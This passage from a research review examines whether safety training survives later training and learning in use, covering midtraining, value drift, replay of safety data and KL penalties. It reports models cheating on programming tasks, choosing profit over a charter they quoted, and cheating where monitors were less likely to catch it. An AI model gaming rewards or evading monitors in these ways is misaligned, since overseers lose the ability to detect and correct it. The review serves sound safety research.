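To tell the two apart, one could measure the lead of a midtrained model over an otherwise identical model without the midtraining, both before and after the later training. Suppose the leads, in percentage points, are:

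| | Near questions, before | Near questions, after | Agent tasks, before | Agent tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generalisation | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Forgetting on agent tasks | 20 | 18 | 15 | 2 |

Both models finish with the same scores, so a test at the end can't distinguish them. The comparison model is necessary because reinforcement learning may change every model's score. In OpenAI's runs, scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning. Scores on the near questions stayed level or fell slightly, except in the model trained on bad conduct, where they rose and then fell. The lead on near questions remained at the end, so the models had not lost everything they had learned. It is less clear whether they ever had a lead on agent tasks.

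Testing a model before reinforcement learning is difficult because a model that has only been pretrained can't do most agent tasks. To solve this, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, midtrained a base model, calculated how its weights had changed, and added the same changes to a finished assistant. They could then test the assistant before any further reinforcement learning.

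The models assigned ships to trade routes, and the midtraining documents described dispatchers who followed a fair-trading charter. When it reasoned in writing, the midtrained assistant followed the charter moderately more often than a comparison model. Its lead shrank slightly after 256 steps of reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and profit favoured the same choice, so most of the weakness was present before the reinforcement learning. The model often considered the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the more profitable ship.

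Khursheed and colleagues found a similar case. Their constitution training reduced cheating on short writing tasks, but on one set of software tasks the models cheated about as often as the original model even before the opposing rewards began. The rule against cheating had not carried over to those software tasks, so there was nothing for later training to erase.

### Models that go on learning in use

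In most current systems, developers can finish safety training, test the model and then freeze its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that if models kept learning on the job, safety training would lose the advantage of coming last. Each job would be another stage of training, and nobody would have chosen its rewards with safety in mind. The essay compares this to the way people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time.

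Several safeguards depend on the model's weights staying fixed after release. Tests before release are less informative if the model has since learned from months of use. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data does less good if the model can learn it later. A model could also revise its values by reflecting on conflicts between its goals, keep the conclusions, and pass them to other copies through a shared memory.

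According to the essay, these risks are much worse when the changes are unlimited and hidden in weights than when they are limited and stored as readable text. In its view, companies are somewhat unlikely to release the riskier kind to the public, although competition could push them to. Learning during use could also help, since developers could correct a failure soon after it appeared.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a stronger claim, that repeated changes will eventually make an aligned system misaligned even if developers keep testing and correcting it. Corrections remove only the misalignment that the tests detect, so undetected misalignment could accumulate. But hidden misalignment is a very specific condition, and it isn't obvious why random changes should produce it. In one of their simulations, systems that drifted quickly were caught and removed, so the remaining ones drifted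 more and more slowly. In a small experiment, one model barely drifted, and another became more misaligned and then less. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents but could still apply to more capable ones.

Some experiments support the idea that early values last. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) taught some models values from the start of pretraining. After further training on 60,000 chemistry samples, every model scored lower on tests of values, but the models taught values earliest kept their lead. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an earlier finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviours, while behaviours from pretraining are far more robust. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept preferences for their first goal.

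Early values can also affect later learning. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one midtrained on profit chose profit 92% of the time. This resembles Geodesic's example of two motives that earn equal reward, where the motive that is stronger at the start prevails.

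Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit eliminated the advantage. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, although the model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. Even with ambiguous cases, reinforcement learning without written reasoning left the charter model only 8 points ahead of the comparison model, compared with 34 points after supervised training.

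Whether a behaviour persisted also depended on what kind it was. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the chemistry training raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early value training gave no clear protection. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that safety training may have lasted in some earlier studies because the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour.

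### Order, mixing and limits

Putting safety training last is the simplest remedy, and in Ung and colleagues' experiments it usually reduced skill only slightly. In Plaut's experiments, however, it cancelled nearly all the gains in helpfulness. It also works only until the next round of training, so a model that keeps learning during use would need repeated safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions a small amount of character training every day before the model resumes its tasks.

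Mixing safety data into later training can preserve safe behaviour without a final stage of safety training, and small amounts can be enough. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, adding 3,000 old safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry samples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2%. Yong and Bach restored refusal rates above 95% in one model by including 50 examples of safe reasoning. Ung and colleagues instead added a third stage of training, which restored nearly all the lost performance using 5% of the original safety data. This quick recovery suggests that much of the earlier learning had survived, though they did not compare it with a model learning the safety task for the first time.

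The safety examples have to cover the situations in which the model might misbehave. Khursheed and colleagues used about a quarter of each training step for questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure, but the models cheated on programming tasks just as much as they did without the questions. The questions were single-turn conversations, but the cheating happened in long programming sessions. Even well-matched examples could only compete with a reward for cheating, not remove it.

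The third remedy is to limit how far later training can move the model. Ung and colleagues forgot less of the first task with a lower learning rate in the second stage, though this may also slow the new learning. Cho and colleagues analyse a KL penalty of strength β. At the optimum, training multiplies the old probability of each way of answering by

$$e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If safe and unsafe answers succeed equally often, the balance between them doesn't change. But suppose an agent asks for confirmation 80% of the time, and only going ahead without asking earns the reward of 1. With β = 2, it would still ask 71% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 35%. Cho and colleagues used values of 0.001 or less, at which it would practically never ask. Their penalty could not have protected a safeguard that the reward opposed. It also applies only to prompts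 from the new training, the weakness that Luo and colleagues identified.

More selective limits are possible. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in the network's internal activity associated with harmful searches and penalised movement along it. This restored the original level of search safety within 200 training steps without reducing accuracy. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine a replay buffer with a limit on weight changes. After each task, they shrink only the part of the weight change that lies along earlier changes. They report better retention than existing methods on six preference tasks in sequence. But if a new task required the exact reverse of an old one, its weight change would lie along the old one, and shrinking it would hold back the new learning, as EWC does.

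For models that keep learning while in use, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also proposes skipping the update whenever a monitor rejects the model's output. Breaking a rule would then not be reinforced, which would remove the conflict instead of balancing it with other training. The method only works on violations that the monitor detects. On one of Khursheed and colleagues' programming tests, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by constitution-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the constitution-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.
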